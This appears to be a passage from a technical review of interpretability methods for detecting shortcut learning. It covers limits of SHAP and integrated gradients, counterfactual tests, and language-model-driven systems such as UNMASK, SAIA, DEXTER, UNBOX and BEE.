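Integrated gradients and the usual version of SHAP meet both conditions. Now suppose a user wants to know whether the output changes when one feature moves a little, by at most $\delta$, from its current value. She sees only the scores and has to decide whether the model relies on the feature in this sense. Her sensitivity is the probability that she correctly detects reliance, and her specificity is the probability that she correctly clears a model that ignores the feature, each taken for the worst case in the class of possible models.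 The theorem states that

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1 .$$

Someone who ignores the scores and flips a coin also achieves a sum of 1.

The theorem assumes that some of the baseline lies outside the small range around the feature's current value, and that the class of models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight lines outside it. Neural networks of moderate size usually satisfy the second assumption.

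A model with one feature shows why the proof works. Let the feature be 1 in the input and 0 in the baseline, and let $\delta$ be 0.2. The first model, $f$, outputs 0 everywhere. The second, $g$, outputs $x - 1$ between 0.8 and 1.2, so it responds to small changes. Below 0.8, $g$ continues as a straight line with a slope $\beta$ that we can choose freely. Since $g(0.8) = -0.2$, its output on the baseline is $g(0) = -0.2 - 0.8\beta$. Completeness then fixes the feature's score:

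$$g(1) - g(0) = 0.2 + 0.8\beta .$$

Choosing $\beta = -0.25$ makes the score 0, the same as for $f$. But raising the feature from 1 to 1.2 changes $g$'s output by 0.2 and leaves $f$'s unchanged. Changing the slope $\beta$ can produce any other score without affecting how $g$ behaves near the input. By linearity, adding up such functions extends the construction to many features, with each feature's score set separately.

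A user who sees only the scores has to treat $f$ and $g$ alike. If she says "the model relies on this feature" with probability $p$, she is right about $g$ with probability $p$ and right about $f$ with probability $1 - p$. The two probabilities add up to 1, so she can do no better than guess.

A score of zero would be correct here if she had asked about removing the feature, since both models output 0 at 0 and at 1. The theorem concerns smaller changes, and Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend only to features with more than a few possible values. It does not cover a tag that is either present or absent. Shapley values can still mislead for such a tag if features interact, as in these two invented networks that score pictures for "horse".

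| Picture contains | Output of network A | Output of network B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Tag only | 0 | −1 |
| Horse only | 1 | 0 |
| Tag and horse | 1 | 1 |

In network A, the tag contributes nothing whether it is added first or second. In network B, it contributes −1 when added first and +1 when added second, which averages to 0. The tag's Shapley value is therefore 0 in both networks, and the horse's is 1 in both, so the explanations of a picture with tag and horse are identical. But removing the tag from that picture lowers network B's output from 1 to 0 and doesn't change network A's.

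Network B is contrived, but people do draw conclusions from scores near zero. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) notes that practitioners typically discard features whose average absolute SHAP value is small. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the estimated survival benefit.

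### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that no guarantee can hold for every model in a rich class, but individual heatmaps can still be accurate. In the planted-word tests of Bastings and colleagues, integrated gradients found all the single-word shortcuts in the LSTM trained on SST-2. Networks used in practice may be far less varied than the theorem allows. All the usual methods recover the behaviour of a linear model exactly. The theorem also doesn't apply to gradients or LIME, which are not complete, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient gives the right answer for small enough changes.

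Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the problem is not confined to the worst case. First, they consider simple curves of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, and calculate that for suitable baselines the sign of a complete and linear score does not match the direction of the curve at least a quarter of the time. Second, they ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the scores could be used to tell which features affected the output. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing almost everywhere. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images no method was much better than guessing.

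The image results are weak evidence about the shortcuts studied in this field, because the experiment treated each pixel as a separate feature. Shortcuts such as a tag or a strip of snow cover many pixels, and a person looking at a heatmap judges the whole region.

Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to state precisely what they want to know and then choose a method that answers that question directly. For a suspected spurious feature, this can mean a counterfactual test. They show that this works if the output never changes more than $L$ times as fast as the feature. Suppose the output is zero throughout a range of width $\delta$ if the model ignores the feature, and reaches at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere in the range if it doesn't. Testing $n$ random values then detects reliance with probability

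$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n ,$$

and never raises a false alarm. The reason is that an output that reaches $\varepsilon$ at one point must be above zero on a stretch about $2\varepsilon/L$ wide around it. (If the point is at the edge of the range, the stretch is half as wide and the user needs about twice as many queries.) With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $L = 1$, the stretch fills 40% of the range, so five queries detect reliance 92% of the time.

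The number of queries needed grows quickly when several features have to change together. With ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, the chance that one random query contains the right combination is about $0.4^{10}$, or one in 10,000, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a user needs roughly 20,000 queries. A user who already suspects the watermark can avoid most of these queries by removing the whole watermark at once.

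Direct queries can also mislead, because the altered input may look unlike anything in the training data. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) blacked out irrelevant parts of a brain scan that a network had correctly classified as "tumor". The prediction changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Across many scans, such masking systematically pushed predictions towards "healthy". LIME and SHAP have the same problem because they compute their scores from altered inputs. A developer who blacks out a hospital tag therefore needs a control, such as the random patches in the COVID-19 experiment.

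## Automated systems that propose a shortcut and then test it

A counterfactual test can show whether a model relies on a feature, but someone first has to suspect that feature. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 use a language model to propose possible shortcuts, in words or in code. A program then alters inputs and records how the classifier's output changes.

### A list of negations, stage by stage

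Chidaksh Ravuru and Shashank Srivastava presented *UNMASK*, a system of this kind for text classifiers, in August 2026. They tested it mainly on BERT and RoBERTa models trained on MNLI. Each MNLI example pairs a premise with a hypothesis, and the classifier predicts whether the premise implies the hypothesis ("entailment"), rules it out ("contradiction") or does neither ("neutral").

The word "never" tends to occur with the contradiction label. Ravuru and Srivastava give an odds ratio of 2.86 for it, but in their detailed results this figure is for a list of 21 negations in the hypothesis, including "never", "no", "not" and "don't".

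OpenAI's GPT-4o proposed the patterns after reading 5,000 training pairs, without their labels, in batches of 40. From each batch it picked up to five patterns that recurred but seemed unnecessary for the task, and wrote each as a line of Python that is true or false for any pair. One line checks whether any of the 21 negation words appears in the hypothesis. Code gives the same answer every time, whereas language models make mistakes when they look for patterns. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, was right 99.5% of the time about simple patterns but only 84.8% of the time about combined conditions.

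GPT-4o produced 625 candidate patterns. Qwen3-32B checked whether each line of code matched its description, and GPT-4o rewrote the faulty ones. After the system discarded duplicates and failures, 172 patterns remained.

Next, a program counted labels and found a listed negation in about 32% of the contradictions and about 14% of the other pairs, which gives the odds ratio of 2.86. A pattern passed only if it had a significant odds ratio of at least 1.5 both in 70% of the pairs and in the remaining 30%. The system ranked the patterns that passed by a score that combines the odds ratio, the share of the label's examples that the pattern covers, and how reliably the pattern predicts the label. It kept the top ten, and the negations ranked eighth.

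The remaining stages examine the model, starting with the screen on examples where the pattern suggests the wrong label. All ten patterns passed this screen for both models, so it saved no work here. Next, for the counterfactual test, GPT-4o rewrote each pair to remove the pattern while keeping the relation between the sentences. The Python line confirmed that the pattern was gone, and Qwen3-32B labeled the new pair without access to the intended label. If either check failed, GPT-4o received feedback and tried again.

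Simply deleting a negation would be an unfair test, as Joshi and colleagues pointed out for "not", because the correct answer may change. Here it is meant to stay the same, so a good model's output should hardly move. If $x_j$ is an original pair, $x_j'$ the edited one and $y$ the label that the pattern suggests, the measured effect is

$$\overline{\Delta p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[\,p(y \mid x_j') - p(y \mid x_j)\,\big].$$

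The system confirms a pattern if this average is below −0.03 and differs significantly from zero. Across the 421 edited pairs for the negations, BERT's probability of "contradiction" fell by 7.9 percentage points on average. RoBERTa's also fell significantly, so the system confirmed the list for both models.

| Pattern | Suggested label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Average fall for BERT (points) | Confirmed for |
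|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | 15.0 | Both |
| Shared words exceed half the length of the shorter sentence | Entailment | 3.18 | 188 | 13.2 | Both |
| More than 40% of all distinct words shared | Entailment | 3.08 | 141 | 11.4 | Both |
| Listed negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | 7.9 | Both |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | 8.6 | Both |
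| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | 11.1 | Both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | 6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | 6.7 | BERT |
| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | 10.1 | BERT |
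| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | 7.4 | Neither |

### Why BERT and RoBERTa differ

The system confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Both models were trained on the same dataset and tested on the same edited pairs, so the difference must come from the models themselves. Label counts could not have revealed it, because each odds ratio applies equally to both models. Removing "no" or "none" from pairs with "there", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise changed BERT's output by 6.8 points but hardly changed RoBERTa's.

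RoBERTa did respond to the longer list of negations, although that list also covers every pair with "no" or "none" in the hypothesis. Its reliance on negation probably comes from other words or other kinds of sentence, which an average over 421 pairs does not show.

The pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.01, failed the test for both models, but it would be fairer to call it undecided. BERT's average fall was 7.4 points, almost as large as for the negations, but the test had only 27 pairs and missed significance. By Ravuru and Srivastava's own calculation, it had about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of the observed size. The result is therefore a poor example of their general point, which is correct, that even a strong correlation does not guarantee that a model relies on the pattern.

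### Edits that change too much or too little

A human reviewer checked 100 of the accepted edits and found that 94 had kept the correct label. On MNLI, 45 of 50 had, and the five failures were borderline cases, such as "never" softened to "rarely". Even this error rate matters for effects of this size, because if one contradiction in ten became neutral, a perfect classifier's average probability of "contradiction" would fall by about ten points, more than BERT's did for the negations. The borderline cases probably had a much smaller effect, but the test has no control edits to measure it.

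RoBERTa's results partly fill this gap. The edits that removed "no" and "none" barely changed its output, so they probably did not weaken the contradictions much, and the change in BERT's output is good evidence of a shortcut. We lack this evidence for the six patterns confirmed for both models.

One published edit shows both kinds of error. The original hypothesis is that no temples in Nepal take the pagoda form because no one knows that style. In GPT-4o's version, the temples "cannot" take that form because the style is "unknown". "Cannot" is also a negation, but only "can't" is on the list, so the code counts the negation as removed. A classifier that relies on negation in general might not change its output. The edit also deleted "all" twice from the premise, and those deletions might be what causes any change in the output.

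The second problem is that when several patterns occur in one pair, GPT-4o tries to remove them together, and each pattern that disappears gets credit for the whole change. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the measured effect is therefore an upper bound on what each pattern contributes. The code also searches only for lower-case words between spaces, so it misses "Never" at the start of a hypothesis and "nothing" before a full stop.

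### Sentiment, toxic comments and chatbot answers

On two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB, the ten best patterns were all lists of evaluative words such as "superb" and "terrible". The system could test five patterns on SST-2 and eight on IMDB, because too few texts contained the others, and it confirmed none of them. BERT's output changed by an average of 0.3 points on SST-2 and 0.7 on IMDB. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, since such words correlate with the label because they express the sentiment that the classifier is supposed to recognise.

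Reassuringly, the result shows that rewriting a text does not in itself change the output much. But the paper goes too far in describing these words as correlations that the model has learned to ignore. To keep a review negative, GPT-4o has to replace "terrible" with some other unfavourable wording, and the classifier can use that instead. BERT may therefore rely heavily on such words without depending on any particular list of them.

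The effects were much larger on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. Six of the ten patterns contained words for religious, racial or sexual identities, and together they covered six of the eight groups that human annotators had marked in the dataset, all except "male" and "female". Removing these patterns lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43 to 52 points, and the system confirmed all ten patterns for both models. These figures come from edits that could remove several patterns at once. In a stricter test that removed one pattern and kept the others, every pattern except a list of interjections still passed for BERT.

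RoBERTa was more robust to shortcuts than BERT on HANS, the challenge set for word overlap, where it scored 74.5% against BERT's 52.4%. It was less robust on CivilComments, where its accuracy on the worst combination of label and identity was 55.7%, compared with 59.0% for BERT.

The largest effect, 67 points, came from derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid", but it is hard to see why these should count as spurious in a toxicity classifier. The system measures correlation and reliance but does not separately test whether the reliance is unjustified. It only instructs GPT-4o at the start to propose patterns that are irrelevant to the task, so the answer to the third question about a suspicious word depends on a language model's judgment.

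Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the first stages to RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models, which score chatbot answers by how good a person would find them. Each example contains a preferred answer and rejected ones. In one part of the benchmark, answers of more than 300 words tended to be rejected, with an odds ratio of 6.4. In the mathematics part, the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" went with the preferred answer, with an odds ratio of 22.7. The highest odds ratio, 161, was for refusals to requests involving personal information.

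The paper says that the system recovers known biases of reward models. But the system had no reward model to test, so the patterns it found are only correlations in the benchmark. One of them, refusing to hand over personal information, may be what makes an answer good. Another, the names of the school houses in *Harry Potter*, had an odds ratio of 3.6 and probably reflects a few questions on that topic.

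### What the proposer does not think of

The system can find only patterns that GPT-4o proposes and can write as a line of code, which excludes most shortcuts based on topic or style. It found the best-known cues in MNLI, word overlap and negation, but researchers have written about both since 2018 or 2019, and GPT-4o had probably learned about them in training. A second run with the open model gpt-oss-120b shared eight of its top ten patterns with the first. This agreement is only limited reassurance, because both models may have learned from the same papers. Planted patterns that no paper describes, like the invented words of Bastings and colleagues, would test the proposer better.

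There is some evidence that the proposer helps on CivilComments. Ravuru and Srivastava compared its patterns with the ten single words most strongly associated with toxicity, which were all insults and named no identity group. They retrained BERT's last layer on data balanced by each set of cues. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 59.0% to 71.8% with the proposed patterns and to 64.8% with the single words. The single words did better with a different repair method, so the comparison is stronger evidence for searching for identity terms than for the system as a whole.

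### SAIA: an agent that experiments on image models

A program can search a text for a word, but it has no comparable way to find a classroom in a photograph. Plumb and colleagues could hide the people beside tennis rackets only because annotators had outlined those people. Image generators that follow written instructions remove the need for such outlines. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, October 2025) uses these generators in SAIA, a system in which a language model runs its own experiments on an image model.

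The language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, receives an image model and a concept such as "teddy bear". It can look up the ImageNet pictures with the highest scores for that concept, generate new pictures, edit existing ones, and get descriptions of pictures and the image model's score for any picture. It lists hypotheses, writes code to test them and revises the list until it reaches a conclusion.

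SAIA then tests its conclusion. Suppose it has concluded that the image model gives higher scores to teddy bears in educational settings. A separate copy of the language model writes ten descriptions of teddy bears in such settings and ten of teddy bears elsewhere. An image generator draws all twenty, and the image model scores them. If the two groups' average scores are too close, SAIA looks for what the high-scoring pictures have in common and starts again. In this example, pictures of a child playing with the bear scored highest, so SAIA revised its hypothesis. It can run up to ten rounds, which cost about three dollars, but it usually stops after two to four.

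To test SAIA, Li and colleagues built 130 models with 18 types of known dependency. Each model combines two existing programs, one that detects an object, such as a bird, and one that checks for an attribute, such as a beach. If the bird is on a beach, the model returns the full detection score. If the bird is somewhere else, it returns a reduced score, and if there is no bird, it returns a low random score. A larger reduction makes the dependency stronger.

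The main measure is the share of twenty generated pictures for which SAIA's description correctly predicts a high or low score. This share rose steadily over the rounds and ended above the results of three methods without self-checking, one of which took the best of ten independent attempts. Some of this improvement is expected, because SAIA revises its descriptions to pass nearly the same test. In a more independent comparison, GPT-4 judged which of two descriptions was closer to the true dependency. When the dependency was strong, it preferred SAIA's description in 59% to 62% of cases, depending on the rival method, which is slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

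Li and colleagues also made ten models that depend on two attributes. Five require both, such as a bench detector that requires the bench to be wooden and on a beach. SAIA identified both attributes in four of these five models, while an earlier agent without self-checking did so in none. The other five models give a full score if either attribute is present, and SAIA identified both attributes in only one of them. For the bench detector that accepts either wood or a beach, it concluded that the model gives higher scores to traditional park benches in natural settings. Such cases are difficult for any counterfactual test, because removing one cue doesn't change the score while the other remains.

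The agent's prior assumptions also affect its results. SAIA did less well on models with unusual dependencies, such as an apron detector that favors men. The image generator is also biased, and almost always draws a man when asked for a person wearing a tie. When most of the generated pictures showed men, SAIA took longer to discover that a tie detector relied on men, presumably because it had few pictures of women for comparison. It still found the right answer at every mixture of men and women that the researchers tried. In another check, they replaced half of SAIA's image requests with empty ones, and it detected the problem in 80% of the corrupted trials.

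A limitation of the benchmark is that it defines almost every dependency with a short phrase, because the program that checks for the attribute takes a phrase such as "a red bus" as input. This suits a system that proposes shortcuts as phrases. The benchmark contains no dependencies on features like a blurred background or faint traces of JPEG compression.

### What SAIA found in CLIP and YOLOv8

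Li and colleagues then ran SAIA on two widely used models. They used CLIP to score how well a picture fits a phrase such as "a picture of a scientist", and they tested a version of the YOLOv8 object detector for autonomous driving. Afterwards they collected real photographs with and without each suspected attribute and compared the average scores.

| Model and concept | Suspected attribute | Generated pictures, with / without | Real photographs, with / without |
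|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | Classroom | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | Traditional laboratory | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| YOLOv8, biker | View from behind or at 45 degrees | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | Crosswalk | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

Li and colleagues consider this strong support for all the findings. The differences are always in the predicted direction, but some are tiny. For a fifth finding, about CLIP and wine glasses, the averages on real photographs were 0.21 and 0.20. One can't tell whether such a difference means anything without knowing how much the scores vary from picture to picture.

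The pedestrian result would matter most if it holds, since a car should also detect people who cross where there are no markings. The gap in the real photographs is large, but it comes from comparing different photographs, not edited versions of the same ones, and people away from a crosswalk may be further from the camera or partly hidden. The gap is also twice as large in the real photographs as in the generated ones, where the surroundings were better controlled, which is a little suspicious. Editing the crosswalks out of the real photographs would be a more direct test.

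Li and colleagues leave the user to judge whether CLIP is wrong to rely on a laboratory setting to identify a scientist. A scientist in ordinary clothes on a street looks like anyone else, so the setting may be the only evidence of the person's profession in the picture.

### DEXTER and UNBOX: describing a model without its data

*UNMASK* and SAIA use real examples, but two related systems need only the classifier. In *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025), a language model fills the gaps in a sentence, an image generator draws the result, and the classifier scores the image. Gradients pass back from the score, through the image generator, to a list of numbers that steers the language model, so the chosen words gradually shift towards ones that make the classifier recognise the target class. GPT-4o mini then captions 50 of the successful images, and a second copy of it turns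 the captions into a report on what the classifier uses and whether it is biased.

*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) needs only the classifier's output probabilities, not its gradients, so it could examine a model on a company's server. One language model looks at how the latest change to a description affected the probability and suggests an improvement, and another rewrites the description. This can take up to 1,000 steps of about 15 seconds each, or roughly four hours per class on two powerful processors.

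The best evidence for DEXTER's reports is a test on 30 ImageNet classes. Carnemolla and colleagues extracted visual cues from each report and generated 100 images with and without those cues added to the prompt "a picture of" the class. Adding the cues raised the average share of images that the classifier assigned to the class from 64.7% to 81.1%. The share rose for 20 classes, stayed the same for seven and fell for three. For "snorkel", adding young people and sharks to the prompt raised it from 41% to 94%.

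This shows that most of the cues are useful, but not that the classifier relies on them, because every prompt still named the object and a cue may just help the generator draw it. "A picture of a puck" never produced an image that the classifier recognised as a hockey puck, while a prompt that also mentioned ice hockey did so 79% of the time. The classifier may need the ice rink, or the generator may have drawn something else when it had only the word "puck". One could test these explanations by generating images of a rink without a puck, just as Neuhaus and colleagues collected images of bird feeders without hummingbirds.

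In a second test, Carnemolla and colleagues planted a known bias in a classifier that distinguishes faces of people in their twenties from faces of people in their fifties. They trained it with too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older one. For the younger group, the report listed the excess of men, but only after suggesting biases about skin tone and facial features that nobody had planted. For a classifier trained on balanced data, the report identified no significant bias in that group. Crowd workers rated the reports 4.0 out of 5 on average, but they knew whether each classifier had been trained with the bias, so their ratings are weak evidence of whether a reader without that knowledge would have picked out the right problem.

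Much of the evidence for UNBOX measures how closely its descriptions resemble class names and image captions. Its descriptions of ResNet-50's classes had a similarity of 0.64 to the class names and 0.63 to captions of the training photographs, compared with 0.03 for random words. These scores don't measure whether the model relies on the features described. Carnemolla and colleagues point out that a description that correctly exposed a shortcut might resemble the class name less.

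During its search, UNBOX gets more direct evidence by taking single words from its successful descriptions, generating images from each word alone, and keeping the words whose images the classifier scores highest for the class. It found that water, waves or marine animals often trigger "snorkel" in ResNet-50, which is consistent with DEXTER's finding about sharks. The image generator might still add a snorkel without being prompted to, so someone should check the images.

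Carnemolla and colleagues also used words from UNBOX to sort the training images of two standard datasets into groups, then retrained the classifiers to do well on every group. Accuracy on the worst group reached 88.6% for birds with misleading backgrounds and 90.0% for hair colour in celebrity faces. Using the true group labels gave 89.9% and 90.0%, so the words must have identified roughly the right images. But both shortcuts are well known, and the language models may have learned about them in training. UNBOX does worse when a cue is hard to put into words. It often failed to arrive at a description for "howler monkey", whose photographs tend to show dense foliage with subtle textures.

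### Where local explanations remain

None of these systems depends on heatmaps or word scores to suggest what to test. UNBOX uses Grad-CAM heatmaps only as illustrations. One shows that the class "horizontal bar", a piece of gymnastics equipment, responds to the straight edge of an unrelated object. In a user study of DEXTER, crowd workers judged whether the generated images matched the regions that heatmaps had marked. SAIA can obtain descriptions of highlighted regions, but this is only one of its tools.

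BEE, which bit-ml introduced in 2026, does not examine individual predictions at all when it looks for suspects. It trains a linear classifier on the features of a fixed image or text model that represents pictures and words in the same space. The weights for each class start out as the representation of the class's name, and training then moves them towards whatever predicts the label. If $s(k, c)$ is the similarity between the trained weights of class $k$ and a concept $c$, the concept's score is

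$$s(k,c) - \max_{j \neq k} s(j,c).$$

If "water" has a similarity of 0.30 to "waterbird" and 0.10 to "landbird", it scores 0.20 for "waterbird", and it is a possible shortcut because water isn't part of the bird. BEE can find this without a photograph of a waterbird on land. But a cue that two classes share scores near zero, so BEE could miss snow if snow is a cue for both "wolf" and "sled dog". A high score also doesn't prove that the model uses the shortcut, so bit-ml recommends adding the suspected concept to inputs and counting how often the prediction changes.

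That last step still examines one input at a time. Each before-and-after pair of texts or pictures is a local explanation in the broad sense, since it shows how one edit affected one prediction. *UNMASK* averages hundreds of them. Explanations of single predictions now come at the end of the search instead of the beginning, which makes their errors easier to check.

Heatmaps and word scores may still be useful at the start, because they can point to cues that a language model does not propose. For example, Pezeshkpour and colleagues usually found the written ratings in IMDB reviews among the top-scoring words. No pattern for ratings appears in *UNMASK*'s top ten for IMDB, either because GPT-4o did not propose one or because it ranked too low. Giving the proposer the highest-scoring words from a few hundred predictions, along with the raw reviews, would be an easy way to catch such a cue.
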